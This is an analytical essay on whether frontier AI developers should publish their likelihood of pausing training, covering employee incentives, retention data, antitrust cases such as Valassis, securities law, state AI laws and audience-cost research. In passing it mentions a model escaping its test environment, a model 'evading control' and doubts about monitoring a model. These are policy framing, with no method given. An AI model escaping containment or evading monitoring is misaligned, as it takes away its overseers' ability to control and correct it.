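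Amodei's statement that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" could help such politicians, because anyone arguing against Sanders's proposal can now quote the head of the company best known for worrying about AI. But he made the statement in an essay that asked for speed limits, so he evidently thinks officials can give up on a pause and still slow companies down. Nobody has tested whether officials will make that distinction or conclude that even Anthropic thinks restraint is impossible.

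A developer could make the distinction easier by publishing both the chance that it would pause alone and the chance that it would pause if the law required its American rivals to stop too. If Developer A's figures were 5% and 60%, legislators would learn that competition was the main obstacle and that a law could remove much of it. If the figures were 5% and 6%, legislators would learn that the developer had some other reason to keep going.

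## Do employees join, stay or leave because of it?

If engineers who dislike the idea of a pause can easily move to a rival, a developer that expects them to leave could have a reason not to pause.

An announced likelihood of pausing can change who applies to a developer, who stays, and what employees do at work. A high likelihood could attract researchers who worry about catastrophe but drive away engineers who want fast progress or whose wealth depends on the share price. It could also make staff more willing to report that a model has done something alarming, if they think the report will lead to action.

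### What a pause would cost an employee

AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees own them only after working there for a set time. Suppose an engineer at Developer A holds $3 million of unvested shares, and a pause would cut their value by 30%, or $900,000. If the engineer thinks a pause is 20% likely, the expected loss is $180,000. If the engineer's estimate rises to 40%, the expected loss grows by $180,000 to $360,000, even if the company never pauses.

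The cost is much smaller if the engineer doubts the announcement. In the earlier Bayesian example, a high figure that the developer lost nothing by publishing raised a listener's estimated chance of a pause by about 3 percentage points, which would cost this engineer about $26,000. When publishing the figure did carry a loss for the developer, the estimate rose by about 21 points, which would cost the engineer about $192,000.

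Even the full $180,000 loss wouldn't make the engineer quit, because leaving means giving up all the unvested shares. But it could affect whether the engineer accepts a rival's offer. Allowing for the chance of a pause, the shares are worth $2.82 million before the announcement and $2.64 million after it. A rival's $2.7 million package wouldn't tempt the engineer before the announcement but would afterwards, unless the engineer thought working for a company willing to pause was worth at least $60,000.

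An engineer keeps vested shares after leaving, so resigning doesn't avoid the loss if a pause lowers their value. These shares give the engineer a reason to argue against a pause, but no reason to quit.

The 30% fall is an invented figure, and a real pause might not lower the share price. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay, though other news may explain that. A pause that prevented a disaster could also save the company and so protect the value of its shares.

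### Warning staff in advance

The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that such losses could stop a company from ever pausing. The people who train frontier models tend to have the highest status and long track records in their lab, so they can rally their colleagues. A sudden pause would leave many of them with little to do, and they could threaten to join competitors en masse. The post predicts a backlash about as large as the one at OpenAI when its board fired Altman in 2023. Leaders who foresee this have a strong incentive not to pause, and any lab that pauses anyway will lose staff to labs that don't.

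Those departures would also make the pause less useful. The engineers would take their knowledge to companies that were still training, and more developers would then reach the dangerous level of capability that had caused the pause.

The post's main remedy is to warn staff in advance. A company could run an internal prediction market, where employees bet on whether it will pause within a given period and the price serves as a probability. It would then tell everyone if a pause within the next year became likely. The post also recommends an up-to-date restructuring plan, paid time off for unhappy staff, and agreements between companies to pause together. Its author admits knowing almost nothing about how the labs are run.

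Commenters suggested paying staff mainly in money that keeps its value if the company stops, which would remove the engineer's $180,000 loss. They also suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a project to join if a pause began. A sceptic replied that a lab that paid people not to advance capabilities would keep talent scarce only until tens of thousands of newcomers had learned the field.

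Advance notice of a pause also gives unhappy engineers months to find another job, and rivals months to recruit them, so it works best if the company can offer them a good reason to stay. An internal figure for the likelihood of a pause would probably leak if thousands of employees knew it, so a developer should choose one that it could defend to rivals and regulators. The market price might overstate that likelihood, because engineers with a lot to lose could bet on a pause as insurance.

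One commenter thought it would be very hard for a company to move so many people within days or weeks, while another pointed out that software companies reorganise all the time and that the people who keep the servers running could carry on as before. Anthropic's transfers of staff from model development to safety work in late 2026 partly support the second view. But the transfers took months, and the company was still developing models, so they were easier than a sudden halt would be.

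### Whether people accept less pay from a responsible employer

If some people prefer an employer that would pause, they should be willing to work there for less pay. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI researchers. The closest evidence comes from *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016), which reports two field experiments testing whether online freelancers asked for less pay after learning about an employer's good works.

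In the first experiment, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents each. Of the 434 workers in the final sample, 342 read about the company's charitable giving and 92 did not. Each worker then stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute task. Burbano set the actual payment at random and gave the task only to workers whose stated minimum was no higher than that amount, so overstating their minimum could lose them the task but couldn't raise their pay.

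Workers who had read the message about the charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. This 11% difference was only marginally significant, so it could be due to chance. The message had a much larger effect on workers with perfect approval ratings. Those who hadn't seen it asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, while those who had seen it gave up about 6 cents of that premium. This matters for AI companies, which compete hardest for the best people, but the comparison includes only about two dozen top-rated workers who hadn't seen the message.

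The second experiment used a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a marketplace for larger freelance jobs. Some of the 79 applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. They bid $73.10 on average, 44% less than the other applicants' average of $130.59. A few very high bids account for much of that gap. When Burbano excluded the most extreme bids and adjusted for differences between applicants, the gap fell to $33 or $28, depending on which bids counted as extreme. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, which may also have affected bids.

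A follow-up, *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019), found that a message about charitable giving made gig workers more willing to do extra work, especially those already inclined to help others. This supports the general idea, but it comes from the same researcher and measures effort instead of pay.

Workers lose nothing when their employer gives to charity, but they could lose their project and part of their wealth in a pause. In Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk workers, those who took the charity as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them well asked for less money. Feeling good about the employer made no clear difference once their other views were taken into account. If AI staff think the same way, a high announced likelihood of pausing would help recruitment when it made the leaders look honest and hurt it when it made jobs look insecure.

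### What recruits tell rival employers

Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many told the companies they turned down that they were joining because of some responsible practice. He doesn't name the practices, so we can't tell whether anyone joined because Anthropic seemed likely to pause.

He also hears these reasons mostly from people who accepted. An engineer who stayed away because Anthropic talked too much about slowing down would probably never tell him.

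Mowshowitz suspects that some of the reasons people give for joining Anthropic are also flattery, because the company hires partly for cultural fit. He nonetheless thinks the effects are usually good, because a rival that misjudges the job market may adopt a safety practice as a result.

Candidates may say they admire a developer's willingness to pause just to flatter it. It would be better evidence if they regularly took lower offers from the developer they thought most likely to pause.

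### Which companies keep their staff

Anthropic, the developer that has talked most about slowing down, also does best in the available data on keeping staff. The retention rates below come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks workers' careers. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that they show the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later. The numbers of arrivals per departure cover only researchers and advanced engineers. They come from Zeki Data, which also tracks careers, and were reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

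| Company | Still there after two years | Arrivals per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, according to Fortune (2025). The ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1.

None of this shows that staff stay because Anthropic might pause. The people in SignalFire's data took their jobs before the summer of 2023 and decided whether to stay well before the 2026 announcements. DeepMind's retention rate was almost the same as Anthropic's. SignalFire's researchers expected some of the movement because Anthropic was the sought-after new start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving team.

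Fast growth also inflates the number of arrivals per departure. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 of these staff it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. Anthropic still did better by this measure, but by a factor of three instead of the factor of four in arrivals per departure.

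Money and ambition could explain much of what remains. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of rivals' pay, shares in companies that had not yet gone public, low morale, and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. People who leave because their employer is falling behind are unlikely to be looking for one that will pause.

### OpenAI's broken promise and the 2024 departures

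In 2023, OpenAI promised computing power to its superintelligence safety team, and it used that promise to recruit researchers. It reportedly fell far short of keeping the promise. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he soon joined Anthropic.

A promise that attracts people who care about safety brings in the employees most likely to notice and mind if the company breaks it. A high announced likelihood of pausing could do the same. If people joined Developer A because of its announced 40% likelihood, and it then kept training despite a serious warning sign, they might leave.

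However, the missing computing power was only one of several reasons for the departures. Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman six months earlier. Leike also objected to OpenAI's priorities in general and might have left even if the team had received all the computing power it was due.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, about a week after the company disclosed that it had paused some of its training. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

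The Anthropic researcher who quit told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he considered the labs' safety work real but inadequate, and thought that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. A higher announced likelihood of pausing might not have kept him, because he doubted that good intentions would survive the competition.

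Two colleagues publicly agreed with much of this and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

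People who broadly agreed about the danger thus made opposite decisions about staying, apparently because they disagreed about whether working at Anthropic made a catastrophe less likely. A published likelihood of pausing would help them judge this only if they learned something new about their leaders from it.

Coxon's resignation carries some weight because it cost him money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI through his shares there, though an industry-wide slowdown could have hurt those too.

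One resignation is weak evidence of how thousands of other employees would react. Coxon had also spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI, and he objected to both companies. He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". Many of them had already called for such conditions without resigning.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

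The employees' letter of July 28 shows how staff can influence a developer from the inside. It had 1,224 signatures by the next day. Based on Andrew Trask's count, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

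We would expect Anthropic's higher share if its warnings had attracted people who worry about AI. But Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders had also signed, so its staff could sign without displeasing their boss. The organisers may also have had better contacts there. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach only a week before, which alarmed people at every lab.

The signatures also don't show how many employees want their own company to pause. The letter asked for a way to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". One OpenAI signatory wrote that they were not in favour of stopping. Another, Leo Gao, wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone, so everyone had to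 coordinate to slow down.

Most signatories, then, may care less about how likely their employer is to pause alone than about how likely it is to join a pause that also binds its rivals, because they would lose less in a joint pause. If all the labs stopped together, an engineer couldn't escape the pause by changing jobs, so the company would have less reason to fear losing people.

The letter also prompted statements from the companies. OpenAI endorsed it and wrote that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Staff can therefore influence a developer's announcements as well as respond to them.

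### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A developer's true chance of pausing depends partly on whether staff feel safe raising concerns, because it can't respond to a warning sign that nobody reports. A dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI is therefore relevant, though it wasn't about a pause.

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

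OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

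The three researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied leaking concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and said they feared the company would use their dismissal to justify restricting outside auditors.

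The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to fire someone who also raises safety concerns, and it may have legal reasons to keep the details private. But the dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who don't know which rule was broken can't be sure they are following it. The three wrote, while defending themselves, that employees were already afraid to speak up. Nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff.

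Such fear would make Developer A's published figure too high. Suppose it announced a 40% chance of pausing because it expects a 40% chance of a serious warning sign, and its leaders would certainly pause if they heard of one. If frightened employees report only three out of four signs, the true chance of a pause falls to 30%, and the leaders may not know it. The company could reduce the problem by telling staff in writing what they may share with outside evaluators and letting them report warning signs to those evaluators directly.

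## What legal consequences can a published figure have?

In the United States, antitrust agencies, shareholders and state attorneys general can take a developer to court over its published likelihood of pausing, mainly under antitrust law, securities law and new state laws on frontier AI. No court appears to have ruled on such a figure, so lawyers have to judge the risks from cases in other industries.

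### Pausing alone and agreeing to pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A developer that decides by itself to stop training has made no agreement, so it doesn't violate section 1, however much its customers lose.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why an agreement among rivals to stop is much riskier. Such an agreement looks like one to limit output, which courts usually treat as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for it. Even if a court did weigh the reasons, it might not accept safety as one of them. When an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly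 hurt people who had never dealt with the developers.

The antitrust risk depends on how developers come to pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that whenever one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, all developers should pause work on similar models until they have added safeguards. The table lists the paper's four versions of this scheme and the antitrust risk of each, as Felstead describes it.

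| Why developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They have promised each other to pause | High: a court could find it illegal per se |
| Each has a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| A law requires it | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

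Rivals can rely on an agreed pause only if it includes commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating. As Felstead points out, these features also help prove that an agreement exists. Developers that lost in court could owe three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

Encouragement from the White House would not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved it. The commitments reported so far under the White House Accord concern safety teams and auditors, and such commitments raise fewer antitrust problems than a joint limit on training would. In June 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were reviewing their guidance on collaboration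 between competitors, and several respondents had asked them to protect joint safety work.

### The Valassis case

A company can face legal action for proposing an agreement that its rival never accepts, even if the proposal is public. The best-known example involves the coupon booklets in American Sunday newspapers. Only two companies, Valassis and News America, published them, and each had about half the market.

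The FTC's *In the Matter of Valassis Communications, Inc.* (2006) describes a price war between Valassis and News America. In June 2001 Valassis raised its minimum price by 5%, to $6.30 per page for every thousand booklets, expecting News America to follow. News America didn't, and it took customers from Valassis. After eight months Valassis cut its price, and by 2004 the price war had brought prices below $5.

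On July 22, 2004, Valassis held its quarterly call with stock analysts, knowing that News America would be listening. Its chief executive, Alan Schultz, said the company would stop trying to win back half the market. From the following Monday, it would quote News America's customers at least $6, well above the market price, but would offer its own customers whatever price was necessary to keep them. Four cheaper offers to News America's customers would expire on August 1. Valassis expected "concrete evidence" of its rival's intentions "in short order". If News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers, Valassis would return to its old strategy.

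The FTC charged Valassis with inviting its rival News America to collude, under section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. It did not find enough evidence to claim that News America had accepted. The FTC argued in its *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006) that even a rejected invitation can help rivals coordinate, because rivals learn what the speaker intends or prefers. It also argued that an invitation isn't lawful just because it is public. Valassis had never given analysts this kind of detail, and they had no need for it.

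Valassis settled by promising not to invite or join such schemes, but it admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, according to Chief Marketer's *Valassis Settles with FTC Over FSI Competition*. No court therefore decided whether the FTC was right, and the commission said it must take great care not to discourage legitimate speech. The case shows what the FTC was willing to challenge in 2006, but it doesn't bind a judge today.

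### Two wordings for Developer A

Suppose Developer A is choosing between "40%" and "40%, or 80% if our rivals slow too". The table compares them with what Valassis said.

| | Valassis | "40%" | "40%, or 80% if our rivals slow too" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on what rivals do | Yes | No | Yes |
| Detail | Prices, customers and dates | Scope and length of A's own halt | The same, but "slow" is undefined |
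| Rivals | One | Several | Several |
| Reason to tell the public | None, according to the FTC | Safety | Safety |

Publishing the 40% figure on its own carries little antitrust risk. Rivals learn something about A's intentions from it, as the airlines did from one another's talk of capacity discipline, but A isn't asking them to do anything, and regulators and employees have good reasons to want the figure.

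The longer wording is riskier because with it A tells rivals what it will probably do in return if they slow down. In the stag hunt described earlier, a believable 80% would be enough to make a rival slow down, which is also why the wording resembles an invitation. If a rival then slowed down, a plaintiff could present the two events as an offer and an acceptance, and sue over a completed agreement.

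A would still have a better defence than Valassis had, because it has several rivals, which would make collusion harder to sustain, and it isn't trying to raise prices. But the defence would weaken if A made the offer more useful by specifying what rivals must stop, how it would check that they had stopped, and when it would resume.

Anthropic has already published a statement close to the longer wording, but without the numbers. In its June essay on slowing down, quoted by Felstead, the company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. No agency is known to have objected. Felstead still thinks Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against an actual agreement.

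Developer A could reduce the risk by using the condition suggested earlier for legislators, "80% if the law required our rivals to slow too". It would then no longer be proposing a private exchange, and US antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby for legislation, even when they do it together.

European law may be stricter, because it prohibits "concerted practices" between companies as well as agreements. In 2016 the European Commission accepted commitments from 14 container shipping lines that had regularly announced price increases in public. The Commission was concerned that the lines were using these non-binding announcements to test each other's intentions. It closed the case without finding that they had broken the law. A developer's forecast of pausing is also non-binding, though its purpose is very different.

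### When a forecast misleads investors

A company doesn't break US securities law just because its forecast turns out to be wrong. In the leading case, *Omnicare* (2015), a company had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it is mistaken. But an opinion can mislead investors if the company doesn't hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if the company omits facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to hear.

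Developer A's 40% would therefore be false if its leaders believed the likelihood was 5%. It could also be misleading if they sincerely believed 40% but had never made an estimate, because investors may assume that a company's published probability rests on some analysis. The figure must also matter to a reasonable investor. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court considers both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. The likelihood of a long halt in training would almost certainly qualify.

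Since 1995, companies have had extra protection for "forward-looking statements", which include management's plans for future operations and so probably cover a forecast of pausing. The protection applies in private lawsuits if the company labelled the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It also applies if the investor can't prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false.

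Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering from this protection. The usual explanation is that a company going public has no history of public reports against which investors could check its forecasts. Companies that don't yet file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) aren't protected either. The forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus therefore lacked this protection, and OpenAI's will too if it goes public. A listed developer's later forecasts can qualify. Judges may still excuse a forecast in a prospectus if specific warnings accompany it.

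A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Appeals courts disagree about how far this rule goes. The Supreme Court agreed to consider the question in a case against Facebook, but dismissed the case in 2024 without answering it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow it down, and reduced the risk that this warning would mislead by also disclosing that it had already delayed a training run.

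### If the board privately thought 5%

Suppose Developer A publishes a 40% chance of pausing while its board privately puts the chance at 5%. An investor who sues would have to prove different things depending on where the figure appeared.

If the figure was in the documents for a share offering, the investor must show that they bought shares sold under those documents, and that it was misleading and important. They don't have to prove that A meant to deceive anyone, although the gap between 40% and 5% would suggest that A did.

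If the figure was in a blog post, the investor must also show that A misled people knowingly or recklessly, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money because of it. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume reliance because public statements affect the price. Knowledge is harder to prove because the investor must describe strong evidence of it before getting access to A's files, so someone inside A would probably have to leak the 5%.

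Even then, Developer A might escape liability if it is publicly listed, because several appeals courts have held that meaningful warnings protect a forecast even if the company knew it was false. The investor would reply that "we think the chance is 40%" describes what the board believes today, and that warnings about the future can't excuse lying about a current belief. Courts have not settled how to treat statements that combine a forecast with a claim about the present.

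The investor may also have trouble showing a loss. Suppose Developer A's shares are worth $100 if it never pauses and $70 if it does. If investors believe the announced 40% chance of a pause, they will pay 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $70 = $88. If they knew the board's real estimate was 5%, they would pay 0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $70 = $98.50. Buyers therefore pay $10.50 too little because of the lie. Only people who sold while the market believed it have lost anything, but the rules on share offerings protect buyers.

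If A instead published 5% while its board thought 40%, every buyer would overpay by $10.50. Securities law therefore discourages developers from hiding a likely pause more than from exaggerating an unlikely one, as long as investors dislike pauses. If investors welcome pauses, exaggerating the likelihood makes buyers overpay.

The SEC can sue in either case. The protection for forward-looking statements doesn't apply to its lawsuits, and the agency doesn't have to show that any investor lost money.

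### State laws on statements about AI risk

Two states have passed laws governing what developers say about risk. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, prohibits developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for handling such risks, follow it, and not mislead people about whether they follow it. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has nearly identical rules.

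| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who pays | Large developers | Large developers |
| Who can sue | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general |

*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, instead gives New York's maximum as $1 million per violation. Either amount is small for these companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. California's legislators considered a $10 million maximum before reducing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

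It is unclear whether these laws cover a bare "40%" forecast of pausing. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in certain kinds of incident, such as a model evading control. The forecast contains no reference to such harm, but Developer A says it would pause for safety reasons, so an attorney general could plausibly argue that the forecast describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Developer A could reply that it might also pause over much smaller dangers.

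Publishing the two factors separately would make it harder for A to argue that the laws don't apply. An estimate of the chance that a serious warning sign appears is close to a statement about the risk, and an estimate of the chance that A would then halt is a statement about managing it. These laws therefore most clearly cover the version of the figure that is most informative to regulators.

Both laws exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A board that announced 40% but privately believed the likelihood was 5% could not claim good faith. An honest board would be safest if it kept a record of how it reached 40%, because a sincere but unsupported guess might not count as reasonable.

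Developer A would take on a firmer obligation if it wrote "we will halt training if a model escapes its test environment" into its published framework, because a large developer can be fined under SB 53 for breaking its own framework. It could still change the rule if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputes the accusation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

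### Lawsuits that quote developers

Older consumer-protection laws may matter as much as the new AI laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition law, which also covers misleading statements to the public, and its public nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and that the Hugging Face attack showed that these assurances were misleading. The court has not yet decided whether this is true. If the claim succeeds, a developer that published a high likelihood of pausing and then kept training despite an obvious warning sign could face a similar claim.

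Plaintiffs can also use a developer's honest statements against it. The same month, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups agree with these statements, writing that the companies "are not wrong", and use them to argue that the developers know the danger and must be stopped.

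A published likelihood of pausing could be even more damaging evidence. If Developer A explained that its 40% combined an 80% chance of a serious warning sign with a 50% chance of halting if the sign appeared, it would be admitting in writing that it expected the sign and might well ignore it. After an accident, a plaintiff's lawyer would need little other evidence to show that the company had known of the risk.

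### Why liability makes figures more credible and rarer

Liability makes an honest figure more credible because it makes publishing a number the developer doesn't believe more expensive, as a costly signal requires. The FTC argued in its case against Valassis that News America might have found the company's analyst call more convincing than a private message, because securities law prohibits false statements to investors. Developer A's rivals could find its published figure more convincing for the same reason. If the figure depends on their behaviour, this makes it more useful for slowing a race but also riskier under antitrust law.

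The strength of this deterrent depends on the penalty. A $1 million fine would hardly deter a large developer that expected to prevent a law by exaggerating its chance of pausing. A shareholder lawsuit over $10.50 per $100 share might, but it mostly threatens developers that understate that chance.

Liability also gives a developer's lawyers a reason to advise against publishing any figure. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, only over statements that are false or misleadingly incomplete. A developer that says nothing outside its required filings therefore avoids most of the risk. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that under the law, companies would probably be safest not discussing catastrophic risk at all.

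A vague statement carries almost as little legal risk as silence. It would be hard to prove that OpenAI was lying when it declined to rule out further pauses, but an email or a board paper can contradict a figure such as "40% within 12 months". Each scheduled update would also give the developer another statement to defend. Not updating the figure is risky too, because appeals courts disagree about whether a company must correct a forecast that was honest when it was made.

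A regulator could remove much of the advantage of staying silent by requiring every large developer to report a figure. New York's law allows the state office that will enforce its reporting rules to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, though it doesn't mention forecasts of pausing. A required figure would also be safer under antitrust law than a voluntary one, because the reporting rule would give the developer an obvious reason to publish it other than inviting rivals to slow down.

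## Does a published figure bind the developer that published it?

Even if nobody sues, a developer may find it awkward to ignore the likelihood of pausing that it announced. Suppose Developer A announces a 90% chance of halting training if a model escapes its test environment, and then one does. If A keeps training, journalists and legislators can cite the 90% figure. A's own engineers can cite it too, and colleagues who want to continue will have to explain what has changed. Managers who took the figure seriously may also have lined up other work for idle staff or warned customers about delays, which makes halting less disruptive even if everyone outside the company has forgotten the figure.

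Together, these effects make up consistency pressure, the harm a developer suffers if it acts against what it announced. Political scientists and economists have measured similar pressure on presidents and central banks. Anthropic's pledge to pause, made in 2023 and dropped in 2026, is one case from AI.

### The price of backing down

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders who publicly threaten another country and then back down suffer politically at home. He called this harm audience costs. The risk of it makes threats more believable, because a leader who was bluffing would hesitate to make them. Leaders incur audience costs only if they fail to follow through, whereas a sacrifice such as OpenAI's delayed share sale hurts the company whether or not it ever pauses.

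These costs are hard to observe in history, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down don't back down. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments instead. Some people read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others read about one who threatened to use force and then did nothing. The United States stays out in both stories, so any difference in approval comes from the broken threat. Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions. They were larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and especially clear among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy.

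A penalty for backing down doesn't guarantee that a leader will follow through. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz hadn't compared the consequences of backing down with those of going to war. The same comparison matters for a pause. Suppose halting would cost Developer A $3 billion, and breaking a pledge to halt would cost it $1 billion in lost staff, customers and trust. Without the pledge, A halts only if it thinks the extra safety is worth more than $3 billion. The pledge lowers that threshold to $2 billion, so it changes A's decision only if A values the extra safety at between $2 billion and $3 billion.

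Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard raised a more basic doubt in 2011, when they looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided clear threats to keep their options open, and the public cared more about whether a policy was right than whether it matched what the leader had said. AI developers have been just as careful in their recent statements about pausing. OpenAI, for example, has refused to rule out further pauses.

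Most research on audience costs concerns threats to act, whereas a pledge to pause is a promise not to act. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy et al., 2015) argues that if people value consistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. A developer that promised not to train and then trained would be in a similar position. But voters can remove a president, while few of a developer's critics can remove its leaders. Staff and customers can leave, and everyone else can mainly complain or press for a law.

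### Central banks that forecast their own decisions

Some central banks publish forecasts of the interest rates they will set. New Zealand's central bank has done this since 1997 and Norway's since 2005. Like Developer A, they are predicting their own decisions, and borrowers and investors react to the prediction.

Jeffrey Campbell and three other economists distinguished two kinds of central bank guidance in 2012. Guidance is "Delphic", after the oracle at Delphi, if the bank only describes what it expects to do. It is "Odyssean" if the bank commits itself to something it may later regret, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Developer A's 40% is Delphic because it is a forecast rather than a pledge to pause, which would be Odyssean.

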